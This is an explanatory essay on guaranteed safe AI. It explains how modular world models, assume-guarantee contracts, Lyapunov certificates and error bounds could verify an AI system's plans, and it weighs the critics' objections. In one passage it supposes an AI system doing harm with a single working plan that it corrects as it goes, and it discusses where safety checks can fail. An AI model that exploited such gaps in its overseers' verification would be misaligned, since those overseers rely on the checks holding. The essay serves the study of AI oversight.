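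Suppose a detailed module tracks the temperature of a flat to a tenth of a degree, and a coarse one records only whether the flat is "warm" (18 °C or more), "cool" (16 to 18) or "cold" (below 16). With the boiler off, the flat loses 0.3 degrees an hour. In one hour it may fall from 18.2 to 17.9, or from 16.1 to 15.8, so the coarse module must allow both a change from warm to cool and a change from cool to cold. It therefore allows a warm flat to be cold two hours later, although a real flat would need nearly seven hours to fall from 18 to 16. A verifier that uses the coarse module won't miss a cold flat, but it may reject a good heating plan. The modeller can fix this with narrower bands, but this makes the module larger.

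Someone still has to compare the coarse module with the detailed one, but they can do this one flat at a time. The reviewer of the whole building then has only three states to read about. This is probably the best use of modularity when one team can't keep track of all the detail.

In practice, modellers often fit the coarse module to measurements without proving how it relates to a finer one. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The engineers used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat, which was the hardest thing to model, and the robot went on to beat most humans. Ammann points out that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from the rubber. That is acceptable in table tennis, where a mistake only loses a point.

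### Does a useful model have to be exact?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that we have no exact symbolic description of the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in some of the landing system's electronics and software, but the proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He expects that, at best, we will get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

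Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need a complete record of the initial state. Dickson considers the need for such a record another obstacle, and mentions that researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

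I think Ammann's argument is stronger than Dickson's for buildings, bridges and power lines. Engineers have long used safe upper limits without tracking every atom, and a module containing such a limit is short enough to review. But she has shown only that a limit could be enough. In a new field, somebody still has to find one and show that it holds, and Dickson is right that this is usually the hard part.

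She also suggests verifying an AI system's actions only a short way ahead, and switching to a simple backup controller before the system leaves the region from which the backup can recover. This fits Simon's argument, since the parts of a nearly decomposable system hardly affect each other in the short run. It protects less against harms that build up slowly, and it still relies on the world model to predict whether the backup can recover.

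### Can we model a virus?

Biology is a much harder case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus does to people, we would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell, much simpler than a human cell, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life.

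Ammann answers that one could guarantee a virus can't infect people without predicting how often a patient will cough. For every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells, one could model whether the two would let the virus in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which she accepts as a drawback of a cautious model.

Her proposal is a good example of a modular claim about biology, and it has a typical weakness. HIV normally needs two proteins on the surface of a human cell to enter it. If the check tested whether any single human protein was enough for entry, HIV could pass. Rejecting everything that binds to either protein would exclude HIV, but also many more harmless molecules. And as Dickson points out, a dangerous sequence need not be a virus, since someone could insert it directly into a cell's DNA.

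Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, letting the machine make only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list. This would avoid most of the modelling, but the board would have to judge the sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. The critics therefore have the stronger case on biology. Ammann herself calls her scheme illustrative and too hard for current capabilities.

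### Does the model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds has the same worry about the whole approach as Labenz, the podcast host: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time asking directly which threats worry us and why they would or wouldn't cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because a reviewer can dispute a written assumption about windows more easily than one hidden in training data. But a written assumption can still be false, and a proof based on it may make people overconfident.

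They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. I find this much less convincing. An AI system could do harm with a single plan that works, and it can correct that plan as it goes along, while the safety model has to cover everything the system might do.

### Describing people by what they might do

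Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They therefore want imprecise models of people, which give a set of possible behaviours.

This works well if the AI system can keep things safe whatever people do. A lift controller can keep the doors shut between floors however often passengers press the buttons. It works badly in the block of flats, because no boiler can keep a bedroom at 16 °C if the tenant leaves every window open on a freezing night. If the set includes this behaviour, the verifier will reject every heating plan. If the modeller leaves it out, the guarantee depends on the assumption that tenants won't do this, which needs evidence. Very wide sets are safe but can make the guarantee useless, depending on the application.

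One critic asked Ammann how anyone would write such a set for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. In her reply to the critics, she concedes much of this difficulty. She doesn't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do, unless those actions average out across large numbers of people. She recommends it for things like electricity grids and supply chains.

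Averages do make some social modules feasible. If each of 1,000 households independently has a one in ten chance of using an electric heater this evening, about 100 will use one, and seldom more than 130. A grid operator can plan for this without knowing anything about individual households. But the calculation assumes that households decide independently, and this assumption fails on the coldest evening of the year, when they all have the same reason to use a heater.

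## How do checks on modules become a guarantee about the whole?

One heating engineer may check the bedroom module, which models how the room responds to the radiator and the weather, while another checks the boiler module that supplies the hot water. Computer scientists combine such results by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each module's author writes a contract stating what the module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If every module meets its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, and the guarantees of the connected modules make those assumptions true, then all the guarantees hold in the assembled model, and nobody has to examine it as a whole.

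### Contracts for a block of flats

Suppose the safety specification requires that a bedroom never fall below 16 °C. The first two rows below are contracts that the modules' authors might write. The last row is what they hope to prove.

| | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom module | The water is at 55 °C or more, and the outside air at −3 °C or more. | The room stays at 16 °C or more. |
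| Boiler module | The gas supply is on. | The water stays at 55 °C or more. |
| Assembled model | The gas supply is on, and the outside air is at −3 °C or more. | The room stays at 16 °C or more. |

The engineer first checks the bedroom module against its own contract. Its hourly rule for the room temperature x, given the water temperature w and the outdoor temperature o, simplifies to next x = 0.85x + 0.05w + 0.1o. All three coefficients are positive, so the coldest possible next hour follows from the lowest values that the contract allows:

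0.85 × 16 + 0.05 × 55 + 0.1 × (−3) = 16.05

A room at 16 °C or more therefore stays at or above 16 °C, however the water and the weather vary within the limits. This one calculation covers every winter within those limits, whereas simulations could only sample them. The boiler's reviewer does an equivalent calculation for the boiler.

Next, someone checks how the modules connect. The bedroom module assumes water at 55 °C, which the boiler module guarantees. No module guarantees anything about the gas or the weather, so the assumptions about them become assumptions of the assembled model. The last row of the table now follows, provided that the room starts at 16 °C or more. The guarantee does not hold on a night at −10 °C, even though both modules have passed their checks.

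Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put the method in a general form, with funding from ARIA. Let φ(x) mean that the state x is acceptable, α(i) that the input i satisfies the assumption, and γ(y) that the output y keeps the promise. A module with update function u and readout function r keeps its contract if

φ(x) and α(i) together imply φ(u(x, i))

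φ(x) implies γ(r(x))

The wiring must pass a similar test. The promises of all the modules, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply each module's assumption. The modules' promises must also imply the promise of the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that joining certified modules with certified wiring produces a certified model, which can serve as a module in a larger diagram. They also prove that a detailed module inherits the contract of any coarser module that faithfully simplifies it.

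Contracts let engineers check the modules and the wiring separately. If an engineer improves the bedroom module and its contract stays the same, only that module needs a new check. The person who checks the wiring only has to read the contracts, not inspect the modules. In a model with 100 modules and 300 wires, that person compares a promise with an assumption roughly 300 times, instead of checking all 4,950 pairs of modules.

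### Who finds the contracts?

A useful assumption must be strong enough to prove the module's guarantee and weak enough for the neighbouring modules to satisfy. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for two communicating programs, a suitable assumption exists whenever the property is true of the pair. But the proof uses the entire second program as the assumption about it, so a reviewer would still have to read the whole program. The method therefore saves work only if the contract is much shorter than the module it describes. Simon's nearly decomposable systems are promising here because a few totals or averages may be all the information about one part that is needed to analyse another.

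*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a very simple rule for two modules, in which only one makes assumptions about the other. According to the paper, experience has shown the rule to be quite useful for proving that a system never does something forbidden.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who helped to develop these rules, has been sceptical about using them. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, he splits a clock into its hour display and its minute display, and then asks "Why Bother?" That's a fair question about a clock, because one person can write down and check the whole thing. The case for contracts is much stronger for a world model that no one person can read, but someone still has to write them, and a bad division into modules may make the proof longer.

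### When assumptions run in a circle

A real boiler may heat the water to 55 °C only if the rooms are fairly warm, since cold rooms take more heat out of the water. The boiler's contract therefore assumes the rooms are at 16 °C or more, while the bedroom's contract assumes the water is at 55 °C or more. Each guarantee now depends on the other. Such circles are common because, as Martín Abadi and Lamport observed in *Composing Specifications*, each component is part of the others' environment.

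Two very simple processes show when a circle is harmless. One stores a number a and the other a number b. Both numbers start at 0, and at each step each process copies the other's number:

next a = b, next b = a

The first process satisfies the contract "if b is always 0, then a is always 0", and the second satisfies "if a is always 0, then b is always 0". Combining these contracts leads to the correct conclusion that both numbers stay at 0. But the first process also satisfies "if b eventually becomes 1, then a eventually becomes 1", and the second satisfies the reverse. The same reasoning would lead us to conclude that both numbers eventually become 1, which is false because they stay at 0 forever.

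The first conclusion follows from the order of events. If either number ever changed from 0, there would be a first step at which it did. Both numbers would be 0 just before that step, and each process only copies, so no such step can exist. No similar argument supports the second conclusion. Each process produces a 1 only after the other has, and because "eventually" sets no deadline, neither process has broken its contract at any point.

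A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Temperature limits are safety properties. If the rooms start at 16 °C or more and the water at 55 °C or more, the guarantees met in each hour satisfy the assumptions for the next, so the boiler's and bedroom's guarantees can safely depend on each other. This requires a delay somewhere in the loop, which modules provide if their outputs depend only on their states.

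In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport point out a flaw in the obvious wording of a contract, "the assumption implies the promise". Suppose the water falls below 55 °C at three o'clock and the rooms fall below 16 °C at four. Because the rooms did not stay warm enough all day, the boiler's assumption was false, and the contract technically counts as met even though the boiler failed first. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the promise to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Under this wording, the contract is broken at three o'clock.

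*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes how rules for liveness properties took longer to develop. Misra and Chandy's early rules for distributed systems covered only safety properties. Pnueli expressed contracts in temporal logic, a logic of statements about time, and proved liveness properties by a form of induction that rules out circular promises about the future. Stark's later rule also excluded circular reasoning, and McMillan then found a rule that allows it for liveness.

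In a world model, the simplest remedy is often to set a deadline. This turns the liveness property "the power eventually returns" into the safety property "the power returns within six hours", which can only fail at a definite moment. A deadline also makes the mistake about the two copying processes obvious. For a to be 1 at step 10, b must be 1 at step 9, so a must be 1 at step 8, and so on back to step 0, where both are 0.

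A correct rule may also fail to prove a true property. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several widely used rules have this weakness, typically for liveness properties but in some cases for safety properties too. An AI system's plan may therefore fail the check even though it is safe. Rejecting a safe plan is a drawback, but it is much better than accepting an unsafe one.

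### Contracts that hold most of the time

Few modules of the real world can promise anything with certainty. Suppose the hospital's backup-generator module promises to carry the hospital's load, on the assumption that the load is at most 800 kW. The module for the hospital's equipment shows that the load exceeds 800 kW on at most 2 per cent of days. When the load is within the limit, the generator fails on at most 1 per cent of days. Then

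chance that the generator can't carry the load ≤ 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

or a little under 3 per cent. The first term counts every day with too high a load as a failure, and the second counts failures on the remaining days. The simpler sum, 2 per cent plus 1 per cent, is a safe upper limit. It doesn't require the two kinds of trouble to be independent, because it already allows for the case in which they never fall on the same day.

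However, the 1 per cent figure must apply to the loads the generator will meet in the assembled model. If engineers tested the generator at random loads between 0 and 800 kW and the hospital nearly always draws 790 kW, the true failure rate may be much higher. Engineers can guard against this by showing that the limit holds for every pattern of loads the assumption permits.

Adding the modules' failure rates also gives a looser bound as models grow. If each of a hundred modules violates its guarantee on at most 0.1 per cent of days, the sum allows at least one violation on up to 10 per cent of days. Addition also can't justify the earlier estimate that the hospital loses both its power supplies on 1 day in 10,000, because that estimate assumed the supplies fail independently. Without that assumption, the two module reviews show only that total power loss occurs on at most 1 day in 100.

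Other rules use assumptions that are themselves about probabilities. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) illustrates one such rule, by Kwiatkowska and her colleagues, with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver.

1. The sender suffers a collision with a probability below 10 per cent.
2. If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 80 per cent.
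3. If broadcasts are that likely, the receiver gets the message with a probability of at least 70 per cent.

The three together therefore deliver the message with a probability of at least 70 per cent. This figure needs no further reduction for failed broadcasts, because the receiver's check already allowed for them in up to 20 per cent of cases. That check is harder than an ordinary one because the software has to find the worst case for the receiver among all the ways the surroundings could behave while still making broadcasts at least 80 per cent likely.

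The rule applies to probabilistic automata, which are modules with a finite number of states, a choice of actions in each state and a probability for each result of an action. Two automata act together only on actions whose labels they share, and the joined model then multiplies their probabilities. People usually have to supply the contracts, though experts in a field often have a good idea of what to write.

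### When nobody knows the exact probabilities

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that the most critical feature for Safeguarded AI's models to capture was imprecise probabilities of reaching a given state. Mertens and colleagues show that assume-guarantee rules can handle such probabilities, within limits.

In one version, the unknown is a fixed number, such as the error rate of a type of sensor that appears in several modules. The modeller writes the probabilities as formulas in this number, and each module must satisfy its contract for every value in an agreed range. The rules still apply, but the checks on the modules are much harder to compute than with known numbers. Mertens and colleagues also give a rule for showing that increasing such a number can only help, or can only hurt, the assembled system. When the rule applies, the modeller often has to check only the worst end of the range.

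In the other version, the probability may change from step to step within a set of possible values. The probability that a tenant opens the window, for example, might be anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent, depending on what has happened so far. Mertens and colleagues prove that the rules work in this case if two conditions hold.

The first requirement is that the set contain every mixture of its members. The range from 5 to 30 per cent meets it, but a set containing only 5 and 30 per cent does not. A tenant's probability of opening the window may switch between those two values depending on events in another module. To someone who observes only one module, the tenant then appears to open the window with some probability in between.

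The second condition is that the model must allow the unknown to depend on the past. If the modeller assumes that the tenant has a fixed habit in each situation, the rules can't be carried over directly. The reason is similar, since events in a neighbouring module can make a fixed habit look, from inside one module, as if it depended on the past. Mertens and colleagues also find that the rules don't fit a common shortcut for joining modules whose probabilities are intervals, which is to multiply the intervals' endpoints.

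So an author who describes ignorance in a natural way can easily write a model that the theorem doesn't cover. Anyone checking an imprecise model has to examine the form of each uncertainty as well as its size.

### Tasks that follow one another

Checks become easier to combine if only one module is active at a time. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which someone chooses an action at each position, chance determines the next position, and each position earns a reward. Each module has entrances and exits, and a string diagram, much like a wiring diagram, shows which exit leads to which entrance. Loops are allowed.

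Suppose a robot collects readings on two floors. On the first floor it reaches the stairs with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise returns to its dock. It has 10 readings when it reaches the stairs, so the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the second floor it reaches the final exit with a probability of 80 per cent and collects 20 readings there on a successful trip, an expected 16. If each reviewer reported only the expected number, one might add them and get 25. But the robot has to complete the first floor before it can start the second, and a reading counts here only if the robot reaches the final exit. The correct formula is

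expected readings = 0.9 × 16 + 9 × 0.8 = 21.6

Each module's report must therefore include the probability of reaching each exit as well as the expected reward. Watanabe and colleagues prove that these two numbers are enough to work out the result for the whole diagram, provided they are given for each entrance, exit and way of choosing actions. They needed category theory mainly to find out how much information each module must pass on.

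On an ordinary laptop, their program solved models with a hundred million positions or more in 6 to 130 seconds. PRISM, a standard tool that treats each model as a single unit, had not finished after 20 minutes on two further models, one with a hundred million positions and one with fifty million. The new program solved them in 22 and 14 seconds respectively. A large part of the gain came from repetition in the models, which contain many identical floors or production lines. When the researchers hid this repetition by giving identical parts different names, the program's running time rose in proportion. A model of an economy would have far less repetition.

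A coarser division can be faster than the finest one. In a model of data packets, breaking everything down to single positions took more than 20 minutes, but keeping the lower layer in one piece took 1 to 3 seconds. Parts that interact heavily should be in the same module, for speed as well as for auditing.

The method requires the whole process to end eventually, whatever actions one chooses. The choice of action may depend only on the present position, not on how the process got there. Above all, the modules must run one after another. Watanabe and colleagues believe that modules running side by side would require much more information from each module than these two numbers. Their method therefore suits an AI agent's plan with successive stages, but not a power grid and an epidemic that influence each other every day.

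### Lyapunov functions

Engineers often want to know whether a system settles down after a disturbance. They can answer this without solving the system's equations if they find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. The number is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls over time. For a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, the marble's energy is such a function.

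With the water at 50 °C and the outside air at 2 °C, the bedroom settles at 18 °C. Let d be the difference between the room's temperature and 18 °C. If we treat the bedroom rule as a continuous rate of change, d changes by −0.15d per hour. The function V = d² is zero only at 18 °C, and its rate of change is −0.3V per hour, so it falls at every other temperature. This makes V a Lyapunov function, which shows that the room returns to 18 °C from any starting temperature.

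For a module, the inputs may be disturbed as well. If the water is a degrees away from 50 °C, some algebra gives

rate of change of V ≤ a²/60 − 0.15 V

V now has to fall only when the room is far enough from rest relative to the disturbance. If the water stays within 6 degrees of 50 °C, the first term is at most 0.6. V then falls whenever it is above 4, so the room ends up within 2 degrees of 18 °C. Engineers call this property input-to-state stability.

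Capucci and Myers noticed that this inequality has the form of a contract, with the size of the disturbance as the assumption and the size of V as the promise. It gives an amount instead of the yes or no of an ordinary contract, so a small breach of the assumption causes only a limited departure from the promise.

To join two such contracts, one adds their Lyapunov functions. Let W be the square of the water's distance from 50 °C, and suppose the boiler's reviewer has shown that

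rate of change of W ≤ 2g² − 0.5 W

where g is the disturbance from an uneven gas supply. The bedroom's disturbance a² is simply W, so

rate of change of (V + W) ≤ 2g² − 0.15 V − (0.5 − 1/60) W

The boiler's disturbance of the bedroom adds W/60 to the total's rate of change, but W falls at a rate of 0.5 W, which more than offsets this. With a steady gas supply, the total always falls and both modules settle. Capucci and Myers use the term "slack" for the amount that one module's fall must offset. Slack adds up as the diagram grows, and the joined model is stable only if the fall exceeds the total slack. In a feedback loop, the disturbance returns to the module that caused it, so two modules that settle alone may keep each other in motion.

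The resting points also have to match. The bedroom module rests at 18 °C only if the boiler rests at 50 °C. Finding the resting point of the two salt tanks took both tanks' equations, so someone may have to look at the assembled model before the separate checks can begin. Many of these certificates are also local, meaning they hold only within a certain distance of the resting point, and a large shock may push the system beyond that distance. The paper supplies only the mathematics and leaves software for running the checks to future work.

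### Adding chance to Lyapunov functions

A related tool works for systems with random disturbances. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train neural networks to reach a target while avoiding danger. Alongside each network they learn a function that starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative, falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target or the danger, and is at least some large number λ wherever there is danger. A quantity that starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and falls on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With λ = 100, the system therefore reaches its target safely at least 99 per cent of the time. They also prove a stronger limit, which matters when a task has many stages.

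They split a long task into such stages and train a network for each. If the certificate for each stage holds from every state in which the previous stage might end, the stages' probabilities of success can be multiplied. Five stages with a 99 per cent chance of success each give at least 95 per cent for the whole task. They demonstrated the method on a simulated robot that moves through nine rooms.

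These methods require a formula for how the system moves, a bounded set of states, and random disturbances that are independent from one step to the next. A simulated robot satisfies all three. A world model would have to supply that formula for its part of the real world, and a gust of wind lasting several steps would break the independence assumption unless the model tracked the wind.

### The conditions that all these theorems share

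The theorems concern different kinds of model, but each requires the modules to satisfy their contracts for every input that the assumptions allow. Good performance on past inputs is not enough, because the other modules may supply combinations that nobody has tried. A guarantee must also refer to the same quantity as the assumption that relies on it. If the boiler's contract guarantees 55 °C at the boiler and the bedroom's contract assumes 55 °C at the radiator, the wiring check may pass even though the water loses several degrees in the pipes. The assembled model must also start in a state for which the contracts hold, since a proof that a warm room stays warm does not cover a room that starts cold.

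In the joined models of Capucci and Myers and of Mertens and colleagues, random events in different modules are independent at each step. If one storm can damage two modules, the model has to include the storm as something that affects both.

The most important condition is that modules affect each other only through their declared interfaces. Every proof in this field relies on this condition to replace the rest of the world with a short assumption about a module's inputs. In the block of flats, the wiring module's contract may assume that the lights and appliances on its list draw at most 10 kW, and their contracts may guarantee exactly that. The theorem is correct for a building without plug-in heaters, but here the tenants' heaters blow the fuses even though every contract holds and every assumption has a matching guarantee.

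Software can check most of the other conditions because the contracts and wiring are written down. But it can't check from the model alone whether the real building has other connections, because the model omits any that nobody thought of.

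## How far does an error in one module spread?

Suppose the wiring diagram includes every real influence, even easily forgotten ones like the tenants' plug-in heaters, but each module is slightly wrong. For example, the pipes lose a little more heat than their module predicts, or a pump fails a little more often. Reviewers can set an upper bound on each module's error. The resulting bound on the assembled model's error depends on the kind of errors, how long the model runs and whether its modules form loops.

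### Modules without loops

For modules that give probabilities, a convenient measure of error is total variation. It is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's real probability and the probability that the model gives it:

TV = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

where P is the real distribution and Q is the model's. If a model puts the chance of a burst pipe at 2 per cent and its total variation from reality is at most 0.01, the real chance is at most 3 per cent.

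Without loops, we can list the modules so that each one reads only from earlier ones. Suppose module i is off by at most εᵢ, whatever inputs it receives. We can then make the model exact by replacing its modules, one at a time, with perfect descriptions of the real processes. Each replacement has a limited effect:

1. The earlier modules stay as they are, so they supply the same inputs as before.
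2. The distribution of the replaced module's outputs changes by at most εᵢ.
3. The later modules respond to any given input as before, so they may pass the change on but can't increase its total variation.

No replacement changes the probability of any event by more than εᵢ, and after the last one the model is exact. With m modules,

TV ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ

A model with 200 modules, each off by at most 0.001, is therefore off by at most 0.2.

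*Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs* (2009) states this rule for one time step of a model in which each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the present one. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the example of a production line where only a machine's direct neighbours can affect it within one step. They prove that an AI system can learn to run such a line with far smaller losses than if it treated the line as a single unit. Their upper limit on the losses is also a sum over the parts. Their algorithms must be given in advance the information about which machines affect which.

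The error can come close to the limit of 0.2. Suppose each of 200 devices independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that its module leaves out. The model predicts no faults, but the real chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.18.

More often the sum overestimates the final error, because later modules reduce the errors they receive. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) measures this with a module's "diameter", the largest total variation between its outputs for any two inputs. If a broken thermostat raises the chance of a cold room from 10 to 40 per cent, the diameter is 0.3. An error of 0.01 in the chance of a broken thermostat then changes the chance of a cold room by at most 0.003.

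The limit on each module's error has to hold for every input, which is hard to establish by testing. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves a bound that doesn't require this. For each module, the bound compares the combinations of inputs and outputs that occur in the assembled model with those that occur in reality. The total error is at most twice the sum of these differences, or 0.4 for 200 modules that are each off by 0.001. However, finding out which inputs each module receives requires running the assembled model, so the modules can no longer be checked separately.

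### The chain rule for relative entropy

Relative entropy is another measure of the difference between two distributions. If an outcome has the real probability p and the model gives it q, then

D = sum over all outcomes of p ln(p / q)

The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the probabilities that the modules give to their parts of it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The relative entropies of the modules therefore add up exactly:

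D(whole model) = sum over modules of the average D of each module, given its inputs

The averages are over the inputs that occur in reality, so reviewers can estimate them from good records.

A standard inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), converts the result back into total variation, sometimes giving a much tighter limit than adding up the modules' total variation errors. Suppose each of 200 modules assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to an event whose true probability is 50 per cent. Each is off by 0.001 in total variation and by about 0.000002 in relative entropy. The relative entropies add up to 0.0004, so the whole model is off by at most 0.014 in total variation instead of 0.2. Together, the errors are small compared with the ordinary variation in 200 coin tosses.

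The chain rule doesn't help with the 200 omitted faults. Relative entropy is infinite whenever a model rules out something that can happen.

### Errors over time

A model that runs for n steps is a chain of n copies of the same modules, and we can replace the copies one at a time too. If the modules together are off by at most ε at each step, the predicted course of events is off by at most nε.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which follows from similar reasoning. The model is right about the first step with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it has been right so far, it is right about the next step with at least the same probability, so it is right about all n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is about 0.37, whereas the sum of the error probabilities reaches 1 and gives no guarantee. The sum gives a weaker bound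 because it counts a run with two errors twice, though over ten steps the two bounds hardly differ.

To keep 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000. If the model has 200 modules with equal errors, each may be wrong only about once in 20 million steps. Testers would need some 60 million trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident of that rate, so they can seldom establish it by testing alone. The formula is very conservative, since it counts every wrong prediction as a possible disaster.

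### When a system forgets old errors

A wrong guess about whether a tenant's window was open last Tuesday makes almost no difference to today's forecast. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, worked out when this fading of old errors keeps the total error small. They wanted to track systems, such as motorway traffic, whose full probability distribution is too large to store. At each step they replaced that distribution with a simpler one that treats parts of the system as independent, which added an error of up to ε, measured in relative entropy.

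Their result depends on the mixing rate γ. For any two present states, the predictions for the next step have some probability in common, and γ is the smallest such overlap. Suppose an open window has a 60 per cent chance of being open an hour later, and a shut one has a 10 per cent chance. The two predictions share 10 per cent for "open" and 40 per cent for "shut", so γ is 0.5. Boyen and Koller prove that each step reduces the old error to at most 1 − γ times its size. On average over what observers might see, the error therefore stays below

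ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

For the window, this is twice the error added each hour, no matter how long the winter lasts. In tests on models of a water purification plant and a motorway, their method was orders of magnitude faster than exact calculation and only slightly less accurate.

The same sum works for modules with wrong contents if we measure their errors in total variation. According to *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024), the overlap of two distributions is one minus their total variation. A step with mixing rate γ therefore has a diameter of 1 − γ and shrinks old errors by that factor.

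A system can forget errors slowly even if each of its parts forgets them quickly. Boyen and Koller give the example of N independent switches that each flip with probability δ at every step. Each switch has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the rate for all of them together is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With ten switches and δ = 0.1, each switch has a rate of 0.2, while the rate for the whole system is at most about 0.01. Forgetting is slow if the true state is "all off" and the model gives some probability to "all on", because the two predictions hardly overlap until many switches have flipped. If the tracked distribution treats the switches as independent, the whole system forgets as fast as its slowest part.

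Connections between parts slow the forgetting. If each part depends on at most r others and influences at most q others, Boyen and Koller guarantee a mixing rate of at least (γ/r)^q. With γ = 0.2, r = 2 and q = 3, this is 0.001, so the limit on the total error is 1,000ε. Influencing many other parts slows forgetting more than depending on many does, because the influenced parts preserve traces of the part's old value. Reviewers should therefore be especially strict with modules that many others read, such as weather or prices.

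In *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (1999), Boyen and Koller also consider parts that usually interact weakly but occasionally interact strongly, as when one car brakes hard in front of another. They track the two cars jointly after such an event, then separately again once the connection has faded. A modular world model could do the same, but it would need a way to detect when a strong interaction begins.

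Forgetting reduces errors about the present more than errors about a whole period, such as a winter. Suppose a module leaves out a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that the power fails, and electricians repair most failures within an hour or two. The predicted chance that the power is off at any given moment is then only slightly wrong. But the chance of at least one failure in a ninety-day winter is about 19 per cent, and the model predicts zero. A safety specification that something must never happen applies to the whole winter. Errors about irreversible changes also persist, so an error about whether a patient survived last night affects every later prediction about her.

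### Feedback and gain

Total variation is the wrong measure for a module that is always slightly off. If the model predicts exactly 17.0 °C and the room is at 17.1 °C, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value, although the forecast is excellent. Degrees or kilowatts are better measures of error for such modules, but errors in these units can grow as they pass through a module.

A module's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge an error in its input. The bedroom module's hourly rule is next x = 0.85x + 0.05w + 0.1o. If the water temperature w is always one degree too high, the predicted room temperature x ends up too high by 0.05/0.15, or a third of a degree. A reviewer can therefore work out from the rule alone that the gain is one third.

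Now let two modules feed each other. The error e₁ in one module's output has a local part d₁, which would remain even with perfect inputs, and a part that comes from the other module's error e₂. If the gains are g₁ and g₂,

e₁ ≤ d₁ + g₁e₂

e₂ ≤ d₂ + g₂e₁

Substituting the second line into the first gives e₁ ≤ d₁ + g₁d₂ + g₁g₂e₁. If g₁g₂ is below 1, we can collect the terms in e₁ and divide:

e₁ ≤ (d₁ + g₁d₂) / (1 − g₁g₂)

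With local errors of 0.01 and gains of 0.5, each module ends up at most 0.02 off. With gains of 0.95, the limit is 0.2. Once the product of the gains reaches 1, the inequality holds however large e₁ is, so it no longer limits the error. This doesn't prove that the errors will grow, since the real errors may partly cancel. George Zames proved the general version, the small-gain theorem, in 1966.

Only the product of the gains has to be below 1, so a single module's gain can be higher. Suppose the boiler module has a gain of 1.5, because cold rooms take more heat out of the water, and the bedroom module has a gain of one third, which makes the product 0.5. If the boiler module has a local error of 1 degree and the bedroom module has one of 0.1 degrees, the predicted bedroom temperature is off by at most 0.87 degrees. Without the feedback, it would be off by at most 0.43 degrees.

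For many modules, Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, put the gains in a matrix Γ, with a row and a column for each module. If e and d list the modules' total and local errors, then e ≤ d + Γe. The errors have a limit if the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which errors eventually grow each time they pass along all the wires once. The limit is then

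e ≤ d + Γd + Γ²d + …

with one term for local errors, one for errors that have crossed one wire, one for those that have crossed two, and so on. The theorem also allows gains that depend on the size of the error, which matters because a module may damp small errors and amplify large ones. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows that for constant gains the general condition amounts exactly to a spectral radius below 1.

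Many weak links can together amplify an error. Suppose each of 100 modules reads all the others with a gain of only 0.01. The spectral radius is 0.99, and the total error can be 100 times the local error. If each module reads only three others, the total is at most about 3 per cent larger than the local error. Simon's nearly decomposable systems therefore need either few, weak links or links so weak that the gains into each module add up to well below 1.

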